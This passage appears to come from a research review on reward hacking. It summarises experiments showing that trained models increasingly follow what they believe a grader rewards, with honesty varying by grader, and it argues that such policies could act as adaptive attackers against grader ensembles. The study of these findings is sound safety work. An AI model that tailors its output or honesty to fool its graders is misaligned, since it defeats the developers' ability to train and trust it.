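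Such reasoning does not prove that a model acts on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how their behavior changed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The measure was

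grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the other authority does

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both preferences and 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader. Without another authority set against the grader, a model might adopt a style just because the documents mentioned it often.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several checkpoints from an o3 training run focused on capabilities. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. They then changed the documents so that the grader rewarded either honesty or completing a task at any cost. The late checkpoint's honesty depended strongly on which of these it believed the grader rewarded, and the early checkpoint's depended on this much less. To check the method, they tested a 120-billion-parameter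 model before and after another group had trained it to exploit rewards, and its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) also reports that a model came to favor hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities training.

A policy like this is closer to an adaptive attacker, and it could weaken two of the protections described above. If it could work out what a grader is likely to accept, it could write that deliberately instead of having to find an exploit by chance. It could also use this skill to produce a new trick for each prompt, so it would not need one that works on every prompt. With a jury, it could aim for answers that all the members would probably accept.

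It would still lack some of an attacker's advantages. It would have no access to the graders' gradients, its beliefs about them could be wrong, and a KL penalty would still apply if the developers use one. Højmark and colleagues point out that following a grader's preferences is different from exploiting its mistakes. If the grader is accurate, a policy that seeks reward may do good work while being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments, even as reasoning about rewards became more common.

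None of these studies tested reward ensembles. Researchers could take two policies of similar ability, one with a large grader gap and one with a small gap, and train both against the same jury. If the policy with the large gap exploited the jury much sooner, results from policies that do not reason about their graders would overstate how well an ensemble protects against policies that do.
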